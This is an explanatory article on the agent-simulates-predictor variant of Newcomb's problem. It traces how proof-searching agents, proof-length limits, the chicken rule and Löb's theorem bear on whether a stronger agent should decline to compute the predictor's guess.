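# Choosing not to compute in the agent-simulates-predictor problem

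## Newcomb's problem when the agent is stronger than the predictor

The agent-simulates-predictor problem, or ASP, is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. An agent must pick between a modest option and a greedy one. A predictor has already guessed which it will pick, and has set out a large reward only if it guessed "modest". The predictor is so much weaker a reasoner than the agent that the agent can work out the guess before choosing. Once it knows the guess, the agent seems to have every reason to be greedy. The predictor can foresee this, so it doesn't set out the large reward, and the agent gets a thousandth of what an agent too slow to work out the guess would get.

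ASP therefore looks like a case in which extra computing power makes an agent poorer. One possible remedy is for the agent not to simulate the predictor. It is much less clear whether a rational agent could choose this remedy and stick to it, since it would be turning down information it could easily get about the prediction its payoff depends on.

### The original problem

ASP is a variant of Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised the original problem in 1960 to test his own ideas, as Benford recalled in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010). The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969, and the debate since then has produced no consensus, according to Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026).

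An agent faces two boxes. The open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with a good record put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to two-box. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes.

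| | Agent takes the closed box only | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expected one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor expected two-boxing | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in either row, but one-boxing pays $999,000 more when we compare only the two cells where the predictor was right. The long dispute is over which comparison should guide the choice.

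An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its act causes. The contents of the closed box are already settled, so the agent uses the same probability that the box is full when evaluating either choice. Whatever that probability is, it expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes than from taking only the closed one, so it takes both.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own act as evidence about the prediction. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a predictor that has been right 99% of the time. At that accuracy, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the agent one-boxes. With these payoffs, evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing, and so disagrees with causal decision theory, whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

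Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also recommends one-boxing, but for a different reason. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace it to two ideas. First, an updateless agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make, and judges policies as they looked before it observed anything. Second, it regards its choice as the output of an algorithm, and when it imagines a different output, it also imagines a change in everything that depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose functional decision theory shares this second idea, compare the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but nobody would expect one to show 7336 and the other a different number. Similarly, an agent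 that imagines its algorithm returning "one box" also imagines that the predictor expected this and filled the box.

The policy idea is the less familiar of the two, and a card game in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how it works. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it reduces *p* to zero and she loses nothing, so an Alice who decides after looking will show it. But Bob can reason about her. If she is the sort of player who shows low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar every time she draws a high card, an average loss of 50 cents per round. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents each round. An updateless Alice keeps the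 low card hidden, even though she knows that showing it would avoid any loss in this round, because she acts on the policy that looked best before the draw.

### Drescher's variant

In Newcomb's original problem, the agent does not know what the predictor predicted. Neal makes this condition explicit, allowing a participant to know everything about the set-up and perhaps something about the predictor's method, but not the prediction itself. The computer scientist Gary Drescher dropped this condition in ASP, which he proposed in April 2010. Slepnev (2011) published the problem in *Example decision theory problem* with Drescher's permission.

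Drescher made two changes. His predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has, rather than running the agent's program step by step. His agent follows updateless decision theory and has enough computing power to run the predictor's entire program.

A weak reasoner can sometimes predict the behaviour of a much stronger one, because general reasoning often takes far less computation than simulation. Anyone can tell, without doing the multiplication, that the product of two even hundred-digit numbers is even. Similarly, a predictor that understands how the agent decides may be able to deduce the outcome of a billion steps of computation without running them.

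The agent runs the predictor's program and gets an answer, "one box" or "two boxes". It then gives that answer a probability of 1, which stays at 1 whatever else the agent supposes. The prediction is therefore the same whether the agent imagines taking one box or both. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more under either prediction, so the agent takes both.

Since that reasoning holds for either answer, the predictor can anticipate it without knowing which answer the agent will find. It only needs to know that the agent will simulate it and then choose in this way. The predictor concludes that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent's simulation accurately shows this, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 without having believed anything false.

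A slower agent with the same decision theory cannot finish running the predictor's program, so it does not know what the predictor predicted. When it imagines returning "one box", it imagines the predictor having deduced this, and so it one-boxes. The predictor knows how the agent reasons and how little it can compute, so it fills the closed box, and the agent gets $1,000,000. The two agents differ only in speed. An agent that follows causal decision theory would two-box and collect $1,000 at any speed, so the extra computing power reduces the payoff only for agents that would otherwise have one-boxed.

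The problem requires a predictor that foresees the agent's choice. It does not also require a prediction that stays the same whatever the agent chooses, though some readers of Slepnev's post thought it did and suspected a contradiction. The prediction is fixed because of how this particular agent reasons once it has seen the answer. If the agent were one that would take a single box even after running the simulation, the predictor would have had different facts to reason from, and the simulation would have ended in a different answer. Drescher likewise concluded that the agent would do better with a decision theory that does not two-box here, provided the predictor can deduce that it does not. The two programs also do not simulate each other in an endless loop, because the agent runs the predictor but the predictor only reasons about the agent, and its reasoning comes to an end.

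One of Neal's conditions for the standard problem is that nothing the participant learns while deliberating should change the predictor's estimated accuracy, which must be the same whether the participant is about to take one box or two. The evidential case for one-boxing depends on this condition, and knowing the prediction violates it. If the agent has seen the answer "two boxes", the predictor is certainly right if the agent two-boxes and certainly wrong if it one-boxes. The agent can then only compare the payoffs of its two actions with the prediction fixed, which is the causal comparison. Neal also describes a case in which causal decision theory recommends one-boxing. If the predictor works by simulating the participant's thoughts, the participant cannot tell whether it is the real chooser or the simulated one, whose choice does cause the box to be filled. This argument does not apply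 to ASP, because Drescher's predictor never runs a simulation that the agent might be.

Drescher credited Wei Dai and others with earlier examples of the underlying difficulty. These were based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* describes ASP as the distillation of a bargaining game. The same pattern arises when two players each write down a share of $10 and receive what they wrote, unless the shares add up to more than $10, in which case both get nothing. A human who faces a vastly better reasoner can write $9, confident that the opponent will foresee this and settle for $1. Contributors to the discussion disagree about whether ASP is a fair test of a decision theory, because the agent's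 payoff seems to depend on how much it computes as well as on what it chooses.

### Facts that calculation alone can settle

The prediction in ASP is a logical fact, meaning a truth fixed by mathematics or by a program's code, which an agent can learn by calculation alone. The millionth decimal digit of pi is another. A laptop can compute it almost at once, but someone who has not done the calculation would be sensible to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one in ten. This is called logical uncertainty, and thinking alone can remove it, unlike uncertainty about a tossed coin hidden under a cup.

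Standard probability theory cannot represent the choice not to compute. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, an ordinary probability distribution gives probability 1 to every logical truth, an idealisation called logical omniscience. A logically omniscient reasoner is never unsure of any digit of pi, for example. In ASP, it would know the predictor's output from the outset, so it would have no calculation to decline. Declining to compute makes sense only for an agent that needs time and effort to reach logical conclusions, as every real agent does. Demski and Garrabrant list combining logic with probability for such agents as an open problem in the field.

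The distinction also explains why updateless decision theory fails in ASP after succeeding in the card game. If an updateless agent saw the contents of the closed box through a window, it would still take one box, because it chooses its policy as if it had not yet looked, and a competent predictor rewards the policy "take one box, whatever I see" with $1,000,000. In ASP, the agent learns the contents by running a program. Dai's theory sets aside observations when it ranks policies, but it takes the results of calculations as given, including the prediction.

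Proposals for escaping the trap fall into two families. In one, the agent declines to compute the prediction, even though it could, because it expects to do worse if it knows the result. It might fix a limit on its search in advance, stop partway through, or build a less capable successor to make the choice. As long as the agent is uncertain about the prediction, it can still see its choice and the prediction as correlated.

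In the other family, the agent works out the prediction but does not let it change what it does. This is logical updatelessness, which extends Alice's attitude to her card from things observed to things calculated. Demski and Garrabrant list this as an open problem too, because Dai's theory assumes standard probability, which logical uncertainty does not fit.

Either kind of restraint helps the agent only if the predictor can foresee it. An agent that privately decides to hold back, in a way too complex for the weak predictor to deduce, may one-box and find the closed box empty.

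### Theories, proofs and soundness

Drescher's phrase about a high-level understanding of the agent is imprecise, and much of the work on ASP replaces it with an exact model, in which programs reason by searching for proofs. A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier ones by a rule. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can go through every possible proof in order of length and stop when it finds one that ends in the target statement.

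Such proofs can be about programs. One way to prove that a program halts after 500 steps and returns 2 is to write out all 500 steps. A proof of this sort grows with the length of the run, but sometimes a general argument proves the same statement in far fewer lines. Simulating an agent therefore corresponds to writing a long proof about it, and understanding the agent corresponds to finding a short one.

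Two formal theories come up repeatedly, Peano arithmetic (PA) and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC). PA has axioms for the whole numbers, covering addition, multiplication and induction, and is strong enough to describe how any program runs. ZFC has axioms for sets, and mathematicians can carry out nearly all ordinary mathematics within it. ZFC proves everything PA proves and much more.

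A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound theory is also consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, since the two cannot both be true. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, so neither PA nor ZFC can prove its own soundness. But ZFC can prove that PA is sound, because inside ZFC one can construct the whole numbers out of sets, check that the axioms of PA are true of them, and check that the rules of inference preserve truth. Someone who reasons in ZFC may therefore pass from "PA proves this statement" to the statement itself, which someone who reasons in PA cannot in general do.

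A reasoner can be strong in two separate ways, in how long it can search and in how much its axioms let it prove. A predictor that works in ZFC but can search only short proofs may face an agent that searches through enormously long proofs in PA. The predictor cannot follow that search, but it can use the fact that whatever the agent proves will be true, and a short argument from there may be enough to establish what the agent will do.

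## Proof-searching agents and limits on proof length

When the agent and the predictor are both programs that search for proofs, we can check whether Drescher's argument holds. In this model, the agent can also decline to compute in the simplest way, by examining only proofs below a certain length. It may then never find the proof that reveals the prediction. Whether this helps depends on how long certain proofs are, and some of those lengths depend on the agent's own code.

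### An agent that chooses by finding proofs

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, described a decision problem as a pair of programs. The program `world()` returns a payoff, and somewhere in its code it calls `agent()`, which returns an action. Nothing in either program is random, and the agent has the source code of both. Newcomb's problem then looks like this, with 1 standing for one box and 2 for both:

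```
def world():
    closed_box = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0    # the prediction
    open_box   = 1000
    if agent() == 1: return closed_box             # the choice
    else:            return closed_box + open_box
```

A proof-based agent searches all proofs up to a fixed length L for ones that link an action to a payoff. It then takes the action with the highest payoff it found. In this version, it takes both boxes if it finds no such proof.

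```
def agent():
    best_action, best_payoff = 2, -infinity
    for each proof of at most L characters:
        if it proves "agent() == a implies world() == u"
           and u > best_payoff:
            best_action, best_payoff = a, u
    return best_action
```

In Newcomb's original problem, the useful proofs are short. Substituting 1 for both calls to `agent()` gives "agent() == 1 implies world() == 1000000", and substituting 2 gives "agent() == 2 implies world() == 1000". Neither proof requires analyzing the agent's code. The agent finds both proofs and takes one box.

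The agent does not take both boxes, so the statement "agent() == 2" is false. In standard logic a false statement implies everything, so "agent() == 2 implies world() == 5000000000" is true. If the agent found a proof of that implication, it would take both boxes.

Slepnev argued that this cannot happen. If the agent could prove two different payoffs for two-boxing, it could also prove that it does not two-box, since `world()` returns only one number. In a few more lines, it could then prove that two-boxing pays any sum, however large. The agent would two-box to get that sum, despite having just proved that it would not. A sound theory rules this out, so the agent never finds the two proofs.

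Nesov (2010) concluded in *Controlling Constant Programs* that each available action looks to the agent like a consistent possible world, because the agent cannot prove which one is actually possible. A reader of the post noted an exception when a proof about the agent's own action only just fits within the length limit L, leaving no room for the extra lines that would make it self-defeating.

A proof-based agent therefore mostly cannot foresee its own choice, but it may well be able to work out what another program will do. Nesov considered a world in which the prediction comes from `agent2()`, a program that always gives the same output as `agent()` but is written quite differently. The agent then has to prove that the two outputs match before it can connect one-boxing with a full box, which makes the proof longer. In ASP, the predictor reasons about the agent in general terms rather than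 being an equivalent program, and the agent has to prove that this reasoning would reach the right answer.

### Slepnev's 2011 model of the problem

When Slepnev published ASP in 2011, he also restated it for programs that search for proofs. The agent examines all proofs up to length L. The predictor examines all proofs up to length N, where N is much smaller than L, and if it finds a proof of what the agent will do, it fills or empties the closed box accordingly. The predictor's one advantage over the agent is that its axioms include the statement that the agent's theory is consistent, which the agent's theory cannot prove, by Gödel's theorem.

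The predictor can then reason as follows, writing X for the unknown number of dollars in the closed box:

1. The agent's limit is high enough for a proof that writes out the predictor's whole run, so the agent will find a proof that the closed box holds X.
2. It will therefore find proofs that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + 1,000.
3. If it one-boxes anyway, it must have found another proof, which says that one-boxing pays at least X + 1,000.
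4. The two proofs about one-boxing disagree, so together they show that the agent does not one-box. But if it does one-box, a proof that writes out its run shows that it does. The agent's theory would then be inconsistent.
5. The agent's theory is consistent, so the agent takes both boxes.

This argument does not use the value of X, so the predictor does not need to know its own answer in advance. It is also short enough to fit within N. The predictor leaves the closed box empty, and the agent proves that the box is empty, takes both boxes, and gets $1,000. Drescher's conclusion therefore holds in an exact model. The first step requires the predictor to prove that the agent's limit, L, exceeds the length of the predictor's own run, so the argument would fail at that step if L were lower.

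### Trusting the predictor and simulating it

In 2015 the LessWrong contributor orthonormal worked out two cases that show more clearly where the problem arises. In both, one program searches ZFC proofs up to a length limit N and the other searches PA proofs of any length, so the first has stronger axioms and the second has a longer search. The cases differ only in which program is the agent and which is the predictor, traditionally named Omega. A real computer cannot finish an unlimited search that finds nothing, so the model includes a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines in one step whether a program ever stops, and hence whether a proof exists.

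Both cases rest on a lemma about programs that return 1 or 2. If ZFC has a short proof that such a program stops within a stated number of steps, then ZFC also has a short proof that the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1.

One half of the lemma is that if PA proves the program returns 1, then it does return 1. This holds in ZFC because ZFC proves that PA is sound. The other half is that if the program returns 1, then PA proves it. This holds because the program stops, so a PA proof can contain the whole run. That proof may be enormous. One reader pointed out that it is longer than orthonormal's estimate, since each line may have to record the program's entire memory. But ZFC only has to prove that such a proof exists, which takes roughly as many characters as writing down the number of steps.

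| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC proofs up to length N | PA proofs of any length |
| Omega searches | PA proofs of any length | ZFC proofs up to length N |
| Agent takes | One box | Both boxes |
| Agent gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the version where the agent trusts the predictor, Omega looks for a PA proof that the agent takes one box or a PA proof that it takes both, and acts on the first it finds. If there is no such proof, Omega leaves the closed box empty. The agent looks for a ZFC proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the action from the first proof it finds.

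The agent cannot find a proof that either action pays $1,001,000. If it found one for two-boxing, it would two-box. Writing out the agent's run would give a PA proof of this, so Omega would leave the closed box empty. The payoff would then be $1,000, and the conclusion of the agent's ZFC proof would be false. A proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000 would also have a false conclusion, because one-boxing never pays more than $1,000,000. The same argument as for two-boxing rules out a proof that two-boxing pays $1,000,000.

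By the lemma, however, ZFC has a short proof that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does. It follows that if the agent one-boxes, Omega fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000. For any large enough N, the proof of this fits within the agent's limit, so the agent finds it and takes one box. PA then proves that the agent one-boxed, so Omega fills the box.

The agent can connect its choice with the contents of the box because it knows that Omega's prediction will be right, though it never learns what the prediction is. The argument works only if the agent's axioms prove that PA is sound and Omega's search is long enough to follow the agent's entire run.

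In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the theories switch roles. Omega's search has a limit, so it stops, and its run can be written out in a PA proof. The agent's search has no limit, so whatever Omega predicts, that search includes a proof that Omega predicts it.

If Omega predicts one-boxing, PA proves that the closed box is full, and therefore that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. The agent would one-box only if it found a PA proof that one-boxing pays that much, and the conclusion of that proof would be false. If Omega predicts two-boxing, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000, and the agent would one-box only if it found a proof that one-boxing pays at least as much, which would also be false. ZFC proves that everything PA proves is true, so it proves that the agent takes both boxes under either prediction. This argument is short, so Omega finds it and leaves the closed box empty, and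 the agent gets $1,000.

A comment on these cases questioned whether the agent makes a mistake when it loses. In that case, the agent's theory does not prove that Omega's theory is consistent. As far as the agent can prove, Omega may reason badly, so a prediction of two-boxing does not show what Omega would have predicted about a one-boxer. Two-boxing may then be right by the agent's own standards. The same comment also gave a reason for unease about this conclusion. The agent's theory proves that one-boxing pays $0 but does not prove that it pays $1,000,000. If the theory were uninformative about one-boxing, it would prove both statements or neither.

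The agent's ignorance here does not depend on the choice of PA and ZFC, because by Gödel's theorem two consistent theories of this kind cannot each prove the other consistent. Slepnev's predictor and orthonormal's Omega both predict the agent's choice by relying on the consistency or soundness of the agent's theory. The agent therefore cannot have the same assurance about the predictor, and the defence in the comment can be made in every model built this way.

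The two cases do not isolate the effect of computing power, because the agent that searches further also has weaker axioms. But the result does not depend on the size of the gap in search power. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* repeats both cases with two unlimited searchers. One has a halting oracle for ZFC. The other works in PA with an extra axiom for every true statement of the form "all whole numbers have this checkable property", and has a correspondingly more powerful oracle. The agent again one-boxes when it has the better axioms and two-boxes when it has more deductive power.

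### A length limit as a way of not finding out

The agent loses because it searches long enough to work out the prediction, so a shorter search might help. This would be the simplest form of declining to compute, because the designer sets the limit L in advance and the agent never has to decide whether to look for the prediction, unlike an agent that sets its own stopping point.

Let s be the length of the proof that derives the prediction by writing out the predictor's run, and let c be the length of the shortest proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. If the agent's limit on proof length, L, is greater than c but less than s, the agent should be able to prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 without finding out what is in the box.

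As an invented example, suppose the predictor runs for a million steps and each step takes 1,000 characters to write out, so s is one billion. Suppose also that a 20,000-character proof shows that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, and another of about the same length shows that two-boxing leads to $1,000. The table shows what happens at three limits if the predictor can foresee the agent's choice in each case.

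| Limit L (characters) | What the agent proves | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Nothing useful | Both boxes, by default | $1,000 |
| 1 million | One-boxing pays $1,000,000; two-boxing pays $1,000 | One box | $1,000,000 |
| 10 billion | The closed box is empty; two-boxing pays $1,000 | Both boxes | $1,000 |

A proof-length limit of one million characters gives the result claimed in the proposal. The agent may have enough computing power for the longest search in the table, but it earns a thousand times as much with the middle one.

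This assumes that the predictor can deduce, within its own small limit, that the agent will stop at one million characters and take one box. It also assumes that no proof much shorter than s reveals the prediction, and that the 20,000-character proof exists.

In the last assumption, c can depend on L, because the limit is part of the agent's code and the proof is about what that code does. An agent with a limit of ten billion characters is a different program, and the predictor may correctly expect it to behave differently. That agent proves that the closed box is empty. If it could also prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, it would have proved two different payoffs for one-boxing, and by Slepnev's argument its theory would be unsound. So the short proof available to the agent with the middle limit is not available to the agent with the high limit, because raising the limit changes which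 statements about the agent are true.

When the agent trusts the predictor, the condition holds at every large enough limit, because c grows only about as fast as the number of digits in L, while Omega searches until it finds a proof about the agent's run. If the agent could prove within its limit that the box was full, it would take both boxes, and Omega would have predicted that. But Omega is the more powerful searcher in this case, so the agent isn't giving up a proof it could have found. In ASP, the predictor is weak and its run is short enough for the agent to write out, so the agent has to stop its search well short of the proof lengths it could handle.

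### Limits that are too short or too long

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory, Slepnev later objected that the fixed limit "is a magic constant in the code", which nobody can derive from the program describing the problem. A limit of one million characters works in the example above, where c is 20,000 and s is one billion. It fails if the predictor's run takes only 500,000 characters to write out, or if the shortest useful proof is two million characters long. A designer who knew both lengths could choose a suitable limit, but would already have done much of the analysis that the agent was supposed to do.

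If the limit is too low, the agent has nothing to compare and falls back on its default action. Sometimes no limit is high enough. A predictor in ASP searches for proofs about what the agent will do, and Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that PA may be too weak to prove the consequences of an agent's actions when other agents are doing this.

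A long search may turn up a spurious proof. This is a valid proof that an action has some consequence, but the statement it proves is true only because the agent does not take the action. Slepnev pointed out that an agent with no length limit may stop at such a proof before it reaches the one that matters. The agent's choice can then make the spurious statement true.

To see how a valid proof can mislead an agent, we need a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem says that PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P is true" only when it already proves P. This holds even though PA is sound, which makes every statement of that form true. Critch (2016) explains in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that this makes self-trust dangerous. If PA could prove "if PA proves P, then P is true" for some false P, it would also prove P, and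 would be unsound.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, used the theorem to show how an agent can fail at a choice as simple as $5 or $10. Suppose the agent looks for proofs about the $5 option and correctly finds that it pays $5. Suppose also that the agent's search order is simple enough for PA to prove that, if there is a proof that taking the $10 pays $0, the agent will find that proof before any proof that taking the $10 pays $10.

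Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5. Then PA also proves that the agent does not take the $10 and, since a false statement implies everything, that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0. The agent finds this proof first, compares $5 with $0, and takes the $5. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if it proves the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves outright that the agent takes the $5. PA is sound, so the agent does take it. The agent has not believed anything false, because the statement that it gets $0 if it takes the $10 is true when it never takes the $10.

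An agent can also receive a spurious proof from someone else. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that takes a proof as input and, if the proof validly shows that some action is best, takes that action. A malicious program can supply a proof that passes the agent's check but still leads it to a bad action.

A length limit could filter out spurious proofs if they tended to be longer than useful ones. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* argues against a conjecture of this sort by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. In its example, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and the other action yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 yields 10.

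PA proves that action 1 pays 0, although anyone who trusts PA would expect it to pay 10. If the agent took action 1, PA would prove that it had done so and that action 1 pays 10. PA would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do. So PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, PA is inconsistent and the payoff is therefore 0. The agent takes the other action and gets 5. The proof that action 1 pays 0 needs no long calculation, so a tight limit on proof length would not reliably exclude it.

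### Removing the limit

Slepnev's 2011 repair, developed with Nesov, removes the limit on proof length. The agent has a halting oracle, so it can determine whether a statement has a proof of any length. It first checks whether its theory proves that it will not take some action, and if so, it takes that action at once. Slepnev and Nesov call this "playing chicken with the universe". Otherwise, the agent looks for a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff.

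The chicken rule prevents spurious proofs in Newcomb's problem. The theory proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it also proved that one-boxing pays $42, it would prove that the agent does not one-box. The agent would then one-box because of the chicken rule, and the theory would have proved something false. A sound theory therefore proves only one payoff for each action, and the agent compares the correct payoffs. The agent takes whichever action its theory proves to be best, if there is one. This is a clear standard for a good choice, and it involves no arbitrary constant.

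The repair does not help with ASP. The agent can now use proofs of any length, including the one that writes out the predictor's computation. It proves what is in the closed box and takes both boxes, just as it does when it simulates Omega. The length limit, though arbitrary, was the only thing keeping the agent from learning the prediction. A commenter on the post acknowledged that the model had a good account of problems with easy proofs about each action's payoff, but not of ASP.

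Benson-Tilsen then asked whether an agent could avoid spurious proofs without the chicken rule by searching in a well-chosen order. For each action, his agent asks the oracle about a list of possible payoffs in order and records the first that PA can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The problem is simple enough for PA to prove the true payoff of every action.

For each action, this agent records either the first payoff on its list or the true one. If PA proved both the true payoff and a different one, it would prove that the agent does not take the action. It would then prove every payoff for that action, including the first on the list, which the agent would already have recorded. So only the true payoffs and the first payoffs on the lists affect the choice.

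An agent choosing between $5 and $10 takes the $5 if it first looks for proofs that the $10 option pays $0 and that the $5 option pays $5. If it first looks for proofs that each option pays $10, the largest sum possible, it takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen proved that the only search order that guarantees the best result for every assignment of payoffs begins, for each action, with a payoff at least as high as any the agent could get.

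That order amounts to a form of the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would find a proof that this action yields the maximum. It would act on a proof of this kind, so PA would have proved something false. Soares and Fallenstein use the same device in their version of the agent, which searches for proofs of the best outcome first and works downwards. They note that it protects only an agent reasoning about its own choice. Suppose someone uses the procedure to find the best of three actions for a program that always takes the worst. PA proves that this program takes neither of the other two, so the procedure can name the middle one as best because it comes up first.

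Benson-Tilsen was not content with the chicken rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself. He was also unsure whether an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. But he took the result as "some small evidence" that agents with unlimited powers of deduction may be unable to avoid crippling their self-knowledge in this way. The chicken rule is a form of logical self-blinding, since it stops the agent from proving what it will do itself. But it doesn't stop the agent from proving what the predictor did, which is the fact that matters in ASP.

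### When short proofs exist

Halting oracles do not exist, so any real agent or predictor has a limit on its search. The ordinary version of Löb's theorem gives no bound on the length of the resulting proofs, and a weak predictor can use only short ones. Critch proved a version that accounts for proof length.

Critch illustrated it with FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent whose source code it can read. FairBot searches for a proof, of at most *k* characters, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two copies play each other, both cooperate if *k* is large enough. One would expect both to defect, because each copy seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate itself, so both searches should fail. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens,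 and none gave the right answer with a valid argument.

Write □ₙP for "there is a proof of P with at most *n* characters", and let P(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, such as "FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy". The theorem concerns a search limit *f*(*k*) that may depend on *k*:

```
If the theory proves:     for every k,  □_f(k) P(k) implies P(k)
then, for some number K,
the theory also proves:   for every k greater than K,  P(k)
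```

For this to hold, *f*(*k*) has to grow fast enough, and how fast depends on how much longer a proof of "this statement has a proof of *n* characters" is than the *n*-character proof itself. Critch expects that in a well-designed system, the longer proof is at most a fixed multiple of the shorter one's length. In that case *f*(*k*) only has to outgrow every multiple of the logarithm of *k*, which is roughly the number of digits needed to write *k*.

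FairBot meets the condition because it cooperates whenever it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its copy will cooperate. The theorem then yields one general proof that covers every *k* above the threshold K. Applying this proof to a particular FairBot only requires writing in the value of *k*, which takes 333 binary digits for a limit of 10¹⁰⁰ characters. A short proof can therefore show what a very long search will do, which is what a weak predictor of a strong agent needs. The theorem does not specify how large K is, so it does not guarantee a short proof for any particular small program.

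Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs with different limits on proof length. Each program's limit is a basic amount plus an allowance that grows with the length of the other's source code. If each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and both basic amounts are above some threshold, then both cooperate, however unequal their limits are.

This applies to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor fills the closed box if it finds a proof that the agent will one-box, and the agent one-boxes if it finds a proof that the predictor will fill the box. The agent will get $1,000,000 even if it can search much further than the predictor. But this agent does not compare payoffs. It proves that the closed box is full and still leaves the $1,000 behind, so it succeeds because it doesn't treat the proof as a reason to take both boxes, not because it fails to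 find the proof.

The agent that compares payoffs does much worse against the same predictor, and Critch's estimate of proof lengths shows why. Suppose the predictor's limit is 10,000 characters, and that quoting and checking one of its proofs takes ten times as many characters as the proof. If the predictor found a proof that the agent would one-box, the agent could quote and check that proof to establish, in about 100,000 characters, that the box was full. An agent with a limit of one million characters would find this longer proof, prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and take both boxes. The predictor would then have proved something false, which is impossible if its theory is sound. So the predictor finds no such proof, and the box stays empty.

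Writing out the predictor's run would take far more than one million characters, because a search through every possible proof of up to 10,000 characters has an astronomical number of steps. A limit of one million therefore meets the condition that L be below s, but this does not protect the agent from this predictor. The agent would have to stop at around 100,000 characters, a modest multiple of the predictor's limit, and give up almost all of its advantage. It may be able to search further against a predictor that looks for proofs of both choices and acts on the first it finds, because the agent would then also have to show that no proof of two-boxing came earlier. Unless it can prove that the predictor's theory is consistent, it may have to write out the search to show this.

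## Whether losing to a weaker predictor is the agent's mistake

Every remedy for ASP assumes that the strong agent makes a mistake when it takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Some people who have studied the problem doubt this, suspecting that the set-up is unfair to agents that are hard to predict, or that the agent was right to take both boxes and never had a million dollars to win. If either suspicion is correct, the agent's loss doesn't give it a reason to compute less.

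### What makes a decision problem fair

No way of choosing does best in every conceivable situation. An eccentric could give $1,000,000 to people who pick an option because its English description comes last alphabetically, and nothing to people who pick the same option for any other reason. Yudkowsky used an example like this in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) to answer the charge that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Unlike the eccentric, the predictor fills the box for anyone it expects to take one box, whatever "ritual of cognition" leads them to that choice.

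A problem is fair in this sense if its payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do, not on how it chooses. Newcomb's problem is fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent would do. The alphabetical prize is not fair, and nobody would take it as evidence that people should choose alphabetically. Losing counts against a decision theory only if the problem is fair, and theorems about which agents would keep their own way of deciding also assume fairness.

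The definition is hard to make exact. Suppose a machine contains a copy of one agent and fines anyone who acts as the copy does. The fine depends only on the action, yet the original agent always pays it, while everyone else can avoid it.

Yudkowsky also proposed a test for mistakes, which is that a rational agent should never envy someone else's mere choice. He was responding to the philosopher James Joyce, who imagined two people facing a version of Newcomb's problem. Rachel takes the extra $1,000, while Irene refuses it and gets rich. Joyce argued that Rachel can wish she were the refusing type and still think she was right to take the money, because she envies Irene's options, not her choice. Yudkowsky replied that only a disposition to choose differently separates Rachel from those options, so she should make the choice she envies.

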